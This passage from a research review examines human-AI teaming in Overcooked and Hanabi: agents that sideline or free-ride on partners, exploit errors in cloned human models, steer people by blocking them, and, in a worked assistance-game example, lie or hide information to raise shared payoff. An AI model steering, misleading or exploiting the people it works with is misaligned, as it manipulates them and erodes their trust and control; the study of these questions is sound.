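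There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. The pair that scored 408 was two programs following the same plan from the first timestep, and a person who has just met an agent can't expect to do as well. Also, a score of 295 is close to what two independent cooks earn, but an agent could reach the same total by attempting mixed soups and making them badly, so the score doesn't show how the team lost the points it could have had.

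Paleja and colleagues do describe one case in which the agent's behaviour is clear. They played the ring-shaped kitchen, Coordination Ring, with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had released publicly. At the start, the person put an ingredient on the central counter to pass it across and save both cooks some walking. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game before putting an onion in a pot, and the team scored zero. When the person gave up on passing and went clockwise like the agent, with each cook fetching and placing its own ingredients, the team scored 40. We can't judge how common this is from one person's games with one agent, but the same agent can fail outright when a person tries to cooperate and manage tolerably when the person leaves it alone, much as HSP and FCP did with the scripted partner.

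The main experiment had 50 participants, ten in each of five groups. Four groups played with an agent whose policy was a small decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. The fifth played with an FCP agent, whose policy was a neural network.

| Agent | What happened between games |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The player could change the agent's rules |
| Self-updating tree | The agent trained for five minutes using the player's recent games, and the player saw the resulting tree |
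| Visible tree | The player saw the rules but couldn't change them |
| Hidden tree | Nothing |
| FCP network | Nothing |

Each participant played four games in Optional Collaboration and four in a Forced Coordination kitchen, and knew the aim was to get the highest score in the fourth. The researchers made both cooks move simultaneously, so the agent could not raise the score just by being faster than a person.

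In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit their agent's tree reached significantly higher best scores than people whose agents had self-updating, visible or hidden trees. So did people who played with the FCP agent. The comparison between editable and visible trees is the most informative because both groups began with the same agent and could read its rules. Both groups presumably learned the game at about the same rate, so the ability to change the agent is the likely reason for the difference. Seeing the rules without being able to change them had no measurable benefit over not seeing them.

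The scores don't establish that the agent's refusal to cooperate was holding people back and that editing fixed it. The original tree averaged only about 171 points in simulation, against 295 for the FCP agent, and had just three leaves, or possible outcomes, after the researchers simplified it. Users could expand it to 16 leaves. Some may have taught the agent to share ingredients, and others may have made it a better solo cook. Either change would raise the score. Paleja and colleagues report team scores and questionnaires, but not how many ingredients passed between the human and the agent.

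The same head start makes it hard to compare editing with FCP. In Optional Collaboration, the researchers report no significant difference between the two groups. That might mean editing closed most of the FCP agent's initial 124-point lead, or that groups of ten were too small to detect the remaining difference. In Forced Coordination, the FCP agent also started ahead, scoring about 403 points in simulation against the tree's 315, and its group did significantly better than all four tree groups. But a few people with editable trees beat the best FCP score in their third and fourth games. Some people could not take advantage of the editor. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew about decision trees tended to improve more, and the average usability rating was a middling 58, with large differences between users.

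None of the five groups came near 408 in Optional Collaboration. Even so, players with the FCP agent trusted their teammate more, and thought it contributed more to the team, than players with self-updating or hidden trees did. This is reasonable, since the FCP agent earned them more points. But people's opinions may not reveal sidelining, because a competent agent that does most of the work by itself can look like a very good teammate.

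### When it doesn't matter who delivers the soup

If an agent has made its partner unnecessary, the team's score shouldn't change much when the person gets better at the game. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) found something like this pattern in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*. They wrote software for running multiplayer experiments in a web browser and demonstrated it with a copy of Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen with one pot. Their agent trained by self-play and delivered 7.5 soups per game on average with a copy of itself.

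They recruited people online to play 20 games in a row, either with this agent or with another person. After they excluded players who were inactive or had left the page, 23 human-agent pairs and 18 human pairs remained. The human pairs improved steadily, but the human-agent pairs showed no statistically significant change, even though the person delivered a growing share of the soups. The person's extra deliveries seem mostly to have replaced the agent's.

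McDonald and Gonzalez think the people were probably learning, but that the improvement didn't appear in the score because the agent could already do most of the task alone. The kitchen's limit on deliveries doesn't explain this, because the teams delivered substantially fewer soups than two copies of the agent did.

This is suggestive evidence of replacement, but other explanations are possible. Delivery is the last step of a long job, so a person who starts carrying finished soups to the counter while the agent fetches onions has changed roles and may be doing less work than before. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people preferred delivering to filling the pot. Participants also earned a bonus of three cents for each dish delivered, and some may have delivered dishes themselves to make sure of it. Testing whether the person had become unnecessary would require games in which the person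 stands still. If the agent delivered nearly as many soups without help, the person was contributing little. If the score fell sharply, the two had found a division of labour that worked about equally well whoever made the delivery.

The contrast with human pairs is also weaker than it looks. Both people in a human pair were learning, but only the person in a human-agent pair was, because the agent's policy was fixed. We would therefore expect human pairs to improve faster even if every person improved at the same rate. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately and didn't assign people to them at random. And a clear trend in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the trends differ, particularly with about 20 pairs in each.

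McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a proof of concept for the software, not as a definitive psychological experiment. Its most useful contribution here may be the length of the sessions. Twenty games with the same partner give a person far more time to adapt than the four games per kitchen in the experiment by Paleja and colleagues. Over those 20 games, the division of deliveries shifted while the score stayed the same.

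### Follow-up work in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the handoff count with a new group of human players. The nearest follow-up, *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026), uses only simulated agents. It points out that a low interdependence count can mean either that the task didn't call for cooperation or that it did and the team failed to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues could tell which because they had examined their two kitchens by hand. Molinghen and colleagues automate that step so that researchers can apply it to many tasks.

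In their game, agents on a grid must reach exits without walking into lasers. An agent of the same colour as a laser can stand safely in the beam and block it while a teammate passes. A logic solver checks whether each randomly generated map can be won within a set time limit without such help. If it can't, the map is certified as requiring cooperation.

The researchers trained teams with five learning algorithms and tested them on maps they hadn't seen. When the maps could be solved without help, training on 500 maps instead of one raised the share of agents that reached an exit from 31% to 81%, and in the best case the whole team got out 79% of the time. When the maps required cooperation, at most 29% of agents reached an exit, and the whole team got out at most 0.4% of the time. The agents had learned to collect the reward for individual exits and leave their teammates stuck behind lasers.

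That result qualifies the reassuring correlation of 0.81 between score and cooperation in Forced Coordination. The score is a good guide to cooperation only if success requires cooperation and the team earns no points until the joint work is done. Overcooked meets the second condition by awarding points only when someone serves a complete soup. If cooks in Forced Coordination earned points for every onion they picked up, a team could get a respectable score without passing any onions across the counter.

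Newer studies with people measure other things. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 40 people played 60-second games in the five original kitchens, and the researchers counted collisions per delivery as a sign of poor coordination. But an agent could keep that count low by staying on its own side of the kitchen and making every soup there. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with one 200-timestep game for each of six training methods. The researchers used a questionnaire to ask them whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it had frequently got in their way. These questions are useful, and the recordings from Counter Circuit could presumably supply the missing handoff counts as well. But each person played each agent only once, for half the length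 of a standard game, which left little time to notice if an agent never picked up onions.

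## Do agents make people do the adapting or the work?

When an agent can play in only one way, its human partner must either accept a poor score or change how they play. Carroll and colleagues saw people change how they played in the 2019 experiment that introduced Overcooked-AI. The experiment compared three kinds of agent, and much of the later research with human partners follows its design.

### Sixty people and three agents

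The first agent trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three networks trained in every pairing. The algorithm periodically replaced the worst network with a copy of the best, slightly changing the copy's training settings. The third agent trained mainly with a human model. The researchers split their recordings of human pairs in half and trained one model to imitate the players in each half. They used one model as the agent's training partner and kept the other, the "proxy human", for testing.

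When paired with the proxy human, the self-play and population-based agents scored far lower than with copies of themselves. They struggled to match even the clone, which only imitates people. The agent trained with a human model did much better.

Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The human-model agent outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01).

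These results are less secure than they appear from the p-values. The 224 degrees of freedom mean that the analysis treated each game as an independent observation, although one person's games probably resemble each other. Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken or the person did nothing, and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they kept the uncooperative games, the effect of agent type fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, which corresponds to p ≈ .018, not the p < .01 they report, and the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Some of those people may have stopped cooperating because their partner was frustrating. But the researchers removed similar numbers of games from each group (between 11 and 15), so the filter probably didn't favour one agent by much.

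It's also unclear why the human model helped. The model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make agents more robust and didn't solve the problem. But Gessler and colleagues later found that self-play agents cope much better with new partners after practising from unfamiliar situations, which makes this explanation more plausible.

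### Who gives way

The scores don't show which partner adapted. The evidence for that comes from observations that Carroll and colleagues explicitly label as speculation. For example, when people collided with the self-play and population-based agents in Coordination Ring, the people ended up giving way. In Cramped Room, these agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way and another route was open. People learned the route and kept clear of it.

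The human-model agent was more flexible, but it didn't always yield either. It tended to carry onions round the ring in a direction that suited the person. When it carried a plate to collect a soup, though, it kept to the shorter path even if the person was in the way.

A team score may reveal little of this adaptation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flexible agent and its partner deliver 8 soups in every game. Another agent has a fixed policy of only travelling clockwise. Its team delivers 4 soups in the first game, 6 in the second, and 8 in each of the next eight, entirely because the person learns to go clockwise too. Over ten games, the inflexible agent's team averages 7.4 soups, only 7.5% fewer than the flexible agent's. If the researchers discard the first two games as practice, both teams average 8.

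Human adaptation may explain why the agents' scores differed less with real people than with the proxy human, which couldn't adapt. Carroll and colleagues guess that it mainly raised the scores of the self-play and population-based agents, since people had less need to adapt to the third agent. If so, the comparison with real people understates how much more adapting those two agents required.

Researchers could measure the burden of adapting by asking people, once they are used to an agent, to play one more game in their original style. A large drop in the score would mean the team had been relying on the person's new habits. The researchers would need to repeat the test with a flexible agent for comparison, because people also get better at the game itself.

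Some newer agents adapt during play. *CooT* (2025) describes one that takes its partner's earlier rounds as input and adjusts without further training. In Coordination Ring, 36 people each played 32 rounds in four blocks, and half of them chose this agent as their favourite partner. If each block used a different agent, as the 144 written responses (four per person) suggest, random choice would have given it a quarter of the votes. Participants often remarked that it improved as they played. This is good evidence that people notice and like an agent that adapts, but it doesn't show how much they were still adapting to the agent.

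### Letting the partner do the cooking

An agent can also leave the work to its partner. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents directly with competent models of human players, the agents in most kitchens never learned to play well and left the human model to collect the reward alone. This is much like the lazy agent problem that Sunehag and colleagues described, except that the competent partner here imitates a person.

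The researchers solved this by starting training with self-play, so that the agent learned to cook, and then gradually replacing its partner with the human model. Scores improved, so the idle agents had been missing points. They were idle because they had failed to learn something better, not because the reward favoured idleness. The problem didn't arise in Forced Coordination, where neither player earns anything unless both work.

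Asymmetric Advantages is a kitchen in which one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soups. In one of the two positions, training worked poorly even with the self-play start, and the agent let the human model do most of the hard work. This is the clearest case of free-riding in the study, but the partner was a program. Carroll and colleagues do not report a count of who carried what when the agent played with real people. Researchers could compare such a count with one from two people in the same positions, to account for the different jobs the kitchen gives the players.

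### When the human model is wrong

Training with a human model creates another way to score well without being a good partner. Write $\hat\pi_H$ for the model and $\pi_H$ for a real person. Training maximises the return with the model, which we can split into two parts:

$$J(\pi_A,\hat\pi_H)=J(\pi_A,\pi_H)+\big[J(\pi_A,\hat\pi_H)-J(\pi_A,\pi_H)\big]$$

The first part is how well the agent would do with the person. The part in brackets is the extra return it gets because the model differs from the person. An agent can increase the total by becoming a better partner or by finding situations in which the model's mistakes help it, and the training signal doesn't distinguish between the two. Any gain from the model's mistakes disappears when a real person replaces the model.

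Because a stuck clone soon acts at random, an agent that meets one in a narrow passage could learn to stand still until the clone wanders off. Suppose the agent and clone deliver 9 soups if the agent stands still and 8 if it steps aside. With a person, who waits for the agent to move, standing still yields only 6. Training with the clone would still favor standing still, and the person would have to learn to give way. No one has shown that the human-model agent learned this, though it would fit the agent's failure to leave the shorter path when it carried a plate.

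Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning "will exploit" the errors a cloned model makes when play moves away from the recorded games. They also gave a planning program one clone to predict its partner, then paired it with the proxy human, which was cloned from the other half of the recordings. The two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. When the program had the correct model of its partner, it did well. This is an extreme case, because the researchers removed all randomness from both players to make planning feasible, so neither could break out of a loop by chance.

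The evidence from real people is weaker. The agent trained with a human model did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the researchers attribute this to the clones, which were especially poor in those two kitchens. This shows that a bad model can hurt performance, but not that the agent had learned to exploit the clones' particular mistakes. Later methods that use human models also have to guard against such exploitation. To show that it occurred, researchers would need to find the moments when the agent gained points from the clone's behavior and check whether people behaved differently there.

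### Steering the partner

An agent can also plan for how its actions will change what the person does. If $h(a)$ is the person's response to the agent's action $a$, the agent solves

$$\max_a R\big(a,h(a)\big)$$

instead of treating the person's behaviour as fixed. It may then choose an action that achieves nothing by itself because of the response it produces.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Overcooked agents to influence their human partners. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings, here of people playing with each other, so the agent never experiments on anyone. It estimates the value of each action from the recordings and can overestimate actions that people rarely took. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for those actions and so gives some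 protection against the kind of error that a faulty human model introduces.

The researchers changed the payoffs so that people's ordinary habits became costly. In one version of Asymmetric Advantages, a soup was worth double if the human delivered it. The trained agent put a plate on the counter near the person and went off to fetch ingredients. In the example game they show, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this tactic, but they did contain people leaving plates on counters and people picking up nearby plates, and the algorithm combined the two. (The doubled payment depends on who delivers, so this isn't pure team reward. It directly rewards the agent for getting the human to do a particular job.)

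In another task, soups made only with tomatoes were worth double. The agent estimated the person's current strategy from the last four game states. If the person seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent stood in the way, and when they turned towards the tomatoes, it went back to its own work.

Hong and colleagues had ten people test the agents and collected 30 games per method in each kitchen of the first experiment. Their agents scored higher than programs that imitated the recorded players. To check whether the gain came from better cooking, they also paired the agents in the tomato task with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the extra points came from people changing what they did. The researchers also point out that teams scored much more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100. That is less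 convincing, since every game starts with empty pots and people improve with practice.

A more recent method rewards influence during training. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, first train a pool of simulated teams in which an agent gets a bonus when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second program learns to recognise which of these teams a game in progress resembles. The final agent then earns a bonus for moving the game towards the style of the higher-scoring teams:

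$$r^{\text{steer}}_t=\max\big(Q(h_{t+\Delta})-Q(h_t),\,0\big),\qquad Q(h_t)=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

Here $h_t$ is the recent history of play, $p_t(m)$ is how strongly that history resembles team $m$, $S(m)$ is that team's normalised score, and $\Delta$ is 10 timesteps. Neither the resemblance nor the score shows whether the agent or the human had to change.

In their study, ten people played alone with each agent, and another 20 played in pairs with the agent as a third cook. For each team size, the steering agent scored significantly higher than two rival agents in only one of three kitchens. With one human partner, this was a kitchen that requires a long chain of steps, where it averaged 251 points against 217 and 174. The researchers acknowledge that their pool of simulated teams may not contain the ways of cooperating that people would prefer. People also trusted the agents less than they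 trusted human teammates.

Autonomous cars are a useful comparison because they need not share a reward with human drivers. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, 2016) built a planner that predicts how a human driver will respond to each possible manoeuvre, then chooses the one that earns the car the most reward. They estimated the driver's goals from recorded driving. Ten licensed drivers then tried it in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

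| What the car did | How the human drivers responded |
|---|---|
| Merged in front of the driver | Slowed down |
| Blocked two lanes | Moved towards the remaining lane |
| Backed up slightly at an intersection | Went first more often |

In these tests, the researchers rewarded the car for getting the desired human response. The drivers' behaviour therefore shows that the planner can steer people, but not that an ordinary driving reward leads it to do so. However, cutting in can also help the car reach its own goal sooner. In a follow-up study, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car also probed drivers, for example by inching into an intersection to find out whether they were paying attention.

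None of these manoeuvres requires the person to believe anything false, so they are different from misleading the person. Steering is also not always bad for the person, since the same planner that made one driver brake let another go first.

### Leadership or exploitation?

People steer each other's behavior all the time. As *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* points out, a driver who wants to change lanes nudges into the gap, and the cars behind slow down. A car that never does this may wait a long time to change lanes. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found that planning around the driver's response was more efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle. The case for steering is stronger in a cooperative game, because the person receives the extra points too. For example, an agent that knows tomatoes are worth double can help a partner who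 doesn't know this by steering them.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018), however, calls a car "selfish" if it considers only its own safety and driving quality, and observes that better planning has made such cars more aggressive. Anca Dragan co-wrote this paper, the 2016 driving paper and the Overcooked work on influence, so the two views come from overlapping groups of researchers. Hong and colleagues themselves call influence a "double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong objective can steer people into doing worse.

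The disagreement is partly about what to compare the person's situation with. Sun and colleagues define the inconvenience that a car causes as

$$\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

where $C_H$ is the driver's cost, such as lost speed or hard braking, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation. They consider three alternatives: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as it was. In one simulation, a human wants to turn right as the car approaches from the left. If the comparison is with a car that carries on as it was, the courteous car goes first, because the human would have had to wait anyway. With either of the other comparisons, it brakes and lets the human go.

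The agent that blocks the onions raises the same problem. It makes the person take a detour they wouldn't take in an empty kitchen. But if the person wants points and would have chosen tomatoes had they known about the bonus, an agent built only to help them might also have sent them there.

Researchers could therefore check whether people endorse what the agent did by explaining the bonus after the game, showing them a recording and asking whether they would have wanted the agent to stand in their way. They could also tell another group about the tomatoes before the game. If those players score just as well without any blocking, the blocking was a rather heavy-handed way to make up for missing information.

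A person may approve of a high score without noticing how much they did to earn it, so researchers should also count the person's steps, detours and abandoned tasks, and how often the agent cut off a route or an ingredient. The best comparison would be an agent that earns a similar score without steering the person. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) shows that asking about effort is practical even in a fairly large study. It recruited 119 people, limited the agents to the speed of an average player, and included a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, after each round.

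Another test is whether the agent keeps steering when the person objects. Overcooked players can't say no, but they can keep walking towards the onions. In the example that Hong and colleagues describe, the agent stops blocking when the person appears to comply by going for the tomatoes. Their scripted partner, which fetched onions whatever the agent did, is almost the right test of persistence. They used it to compare scores, but the same games could show how long the agent keeps blocking.

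## Can a shared reward teach an agent to mislead its partner?

Misleading someone, unlike steering them, always involves a false belief. There is a good argument that an agent gains nothing from its partner holding a false belief when the two share a reward.

Start with a person choosing alone. Let $u(a,s)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the world is in state $s$, and let $o$ be something the person could observe before choosing. Then

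$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid o]\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The left side is the average payoff of someone who sees $o$ and then makes the best choice. The right side is the highest average payoff they can get without seeing it. The left side can't be smaller, because the person is free to ignore $o$.

The argument extends to two players who share a payoff. If an agent can give its partner extra information without directly reducing that payoff, doing so doesn't lower the best payoff the pair can reach, because the partner can ignore the information. But this assumes that the partner reasons perfectly and knows how the agent behaves.

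### When hiding something helps

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, worked out when the argument holds and when it fails. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows exactly what determines it. In the partially observable version, each player also sees only part of the world.

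The assistant *interferes* with the human's observations if it takes an action that gives the human a less informative signal than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by deleting or scrambling parts, without knowing the true state.

In one of their examples, honesty wins. An assistant tries to install CUDA, which is software for running programs on graphics processors, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. If the assistant leaves the error log switched off, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the human does better to skip it and gets 0. If the assistant switches the log on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The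 best policy is therefore to let the human see the failures. (An assistant trained to win the human's approval might do better by hiding them, but that is a different reward.)

Emmons and colleagues prove that this generalises. If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes.

A shared reward can favor hiding information from the human when the assistant has private information it can't simply pass on. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the other software, but the human can't, and the assistant can only delete entries from the list. If one of four available versions is compatible (numbers invented for this example), a human who sees the full list has a 25% chance of picking the right one. If the assistant deletes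 the three incompatible versions, the human always gets it right. In this game, every optimal pair of policies has the assistant deleting entries, even though the human plays perfectly.

A human who takes the assistant's list at face value will wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable, although the mistake does them no harm. But a human who knows the assistant's policy believes nothing false and learns which versions are compatible. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They also prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy rather than its individual actions, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference. The original argument therefore still holds when the human is perfectly rational and knows the assistant's policy.

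Letting the assistant send messages would also, in theory, remove the need to delete anything, but messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

### When the human isn't a perfect reasoner

Another of their examples comes much closer to deception. A human has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors for a job, one made by AMD and the other by Intel. Getting the preferred brand is worth 1 point. Later, the assistant must choose for the human between an ordinary computer and one with a graphics processor, without knowing which the human prefers. Getting that choice right is worth 10 points.

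This calculation assumes that every preference is equally likely. If the assistant describes both computers accurately, the human picks the preferred brand for 1 point. That choice doesn't show whether the human wants a graphics processor, so the assistant has to guess, for another 5 points on average. If the assistant instead falsely labels one of the computers as having a graphics processor, the human's choice shows whether they want one. The human can no longer tell the brands apart and gets 0.5 points on average, but the assistant then earns the full 10. Lying raises the average total from 6 to 10.5.

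The lie is useful only because the human chooses whatever looks best at the time. A perfectly rational pair could agree that picking the first computer means "I like graphics processors" and earn the same 10.5 honestly, but real people are unlikely to invent such a code. An optimal pair with no interference also exists if both sides can send messages. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant with many decisions to make can't keep asking questions, which is fair in general, but one question would be enough in this example.

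People also make mistakes, and an assistant can plan around them. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)]}$$

so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes overall.

Suppose a human must choose between two options for a computer command. The worse option is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which says which option is better and by how much, or a short summary that says only which is better. With $\beta=1$, a human who reads the manual averages

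$$\frac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}+\frac12\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.862$$

A human who reads the summary knows only that the better option is worth 4 on average, and gets

$$4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+1}\approx 3.928$$

The summary yields about 0.07 more points. A human who made no mistakes would get 4 points either way, so the whole advantage comes from human error.

The summary earns more than the manual because humans who know that only 1 point is at stake get careless and choose the wrong option 27% of the time. Emmons and colleagues informally explain the result by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their mathematics does not include reading difficulty. The effect reverses for very error-prone people. With $\beta=0.1$, the manual earns 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because such people need to know that the stakes are high before they choose with any care. The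 result therefore depends heavily on what kind of mistakes people make. Everything in the summary is true, so it does not mislead anyone.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products. The human sees one part of each product's value, while the assistant sees the other part for some of the products and can hide products from the human. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which sidelined the human by leaving them nothing to choose. When the human was more competent, hiding too many products lowered the score because it threw away information that only the human had.

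These results concern the best possible policies, which training may not find, and no people took part. They show that a shared reward can favour giving a false impression to someone who takes what they see at face value.

### When "red" means "play your newest card"

Trained agents can also mislead people even when the reward gives them no reason to. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a Hanabi agent, BAD, that averaged 24.17 points out of 25 when playing with a copy of itself. When one copy hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80% of cases. The code is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and a single hint is enough to get it played.

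Suppose a person takes the second seat and nobody has played a card yet. The person's oldest card is a red 3 and their newest is a blue 1. The blue 1 is playable, so BAD hints "red", and the person learns that their oldest card is red. Only three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so taken literally, the hint makes that card about 30% likely to be playable.

In Hanabi, people usually hint playable cards, a habit that can develop without any agreement, as *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) explains. If an agent hints a red card that can't be played yet, its human partner assumes it is the one to play, plays it, and the team loses a life.

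The agent misled the person, because its action led them to believe something false. However, training never rewarded that false belief. BAD's copy understood the hint correctly, and the person's misunderstanding loses BAD points too. BAD also occasionally plays a card it knows will fail in order to tell its partner something. A person would probably take this for a blunder, but training didn't reward that misunderstanding either.

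### Training away the secret codes

*Other-play*, which Hu and colleagues proposed in the paper with the ten levers, attacks these codes by changing what the training partner sees. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours around. Other-play looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

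where $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy with its colours swapped. In practice, each player sees the colours under its own random swap in every training game. A hint of "red" is then equally likely to reach the partner as any of the five colours, so a code that depends on "red" tells the partner nothing. The literal content of the hint survives, because the partner still learns which of its cards match.

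Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points but still lost all three lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. These averages include points earned before the last life was lost, although the strict rules score such games as zero. The difference between the agents is large for such a small study.

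One reason may be that other-play removes only codes that treat the colours differently. One of the trained agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are swapped. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can also leave separately trained agents with equally good but incompatible policies. They fixed this by adding a tie-breaking rule, but concluded that an arbitrary rule is what this line of research was trying to avoid.

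Another approach stops agents from reading anything into each other's past actions. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the agent learns to act as if all past moves were random, while expecting its partner to play sensibly from now on. At each turn, the training program draws a possible hand that fits the literal evidence, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply from that hand, and trains the agent on the result. A random player is equally likely to hint "red" whatever the newest card is, so the hint can't come to mean "play your newest card".

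In one small game, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain 0.5 points.

Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code and score 10 with their own partner. With a stranger they score 10 or −10, depending on whether the two learned the same code. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so guessing would score 0 on average and he declines to guess, which scores 0.5. Alice can instead end the game for 1, or remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, for $10-5=5$. She therefore removes the barrier, and the pair scores 5 even if they have never met.

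People do read meaning into hints, so an agent that reads none will miss a lot of what a person is trying to tell it. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, which hints useful facts, and so on upwards. They tested the agents in Hanabi with copies of themselves, with separately trained copies, and with a clone of human play:

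| Training method | Same agent | Separately trained copy | Human clone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents came from earlier work and used different networks, so that row isn't strictly comparable. Level 1 scores about 3 points lower with its own copy but is far easier for a stranger to play with. The higher levels recover those points and also score higher with the clone.

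### How people got on with Hanabi agents

People can score well without understanding their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an agent trained with other-play and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The players didn't know which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to like it more.

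The study found no significant difference in score between the learned agent and SmartBot (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) notes that SmartBot uses common human conventions, which is a plausible reason for the preference. With 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in score, but it is good evidence that removing colour codes didn't make the learned agent easy to understand.

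Agents that learn from human games can do much better. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people played Hanabi anonymously with strangers, who were either experts with over 500 hours of experience or AI agents. People scored higher with two agents trained on human data than with the experts. According to the paper, experts mostly play with people they know, so they may not have been at their best with strangers. Even so, the result suggests that learned agents are not bound to confuse people.

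The most systematic comparison now uses programs in place of people. Dizdarević and colleagues tested agents with their human proxies, the clones they had improved by reinforcement learning, and hosted them online so that other researchers could do the same. These were the first two-player results, over 1,000 games per method (100 for the language model DeepSeek-R1):

| Method | Mean score | Median |
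|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. The clone in the second row was trained on only 1,858 games. When the researchers used their full set of about 100,000 games, the best response to the clone scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other (22.76). DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current language models.

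Other-play's median is much higher than its mean, which suggests that most games went well but a large minority scored zero because the team ran out of lives. If the other games averaged about 20 points, roughly 30% would have ended that way. Misread hints are a likely cause, although the scores alone can't confirm it. The proxies imitate players who follow a published set of conventions, so a method could do badly with them and still suit casual players.

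### Misunderstanding or deception?

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, looked for signs that a partner's choices convey something beyond the literal content of the hints. For each card that someone played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. They then subtracted the actual failure rate:

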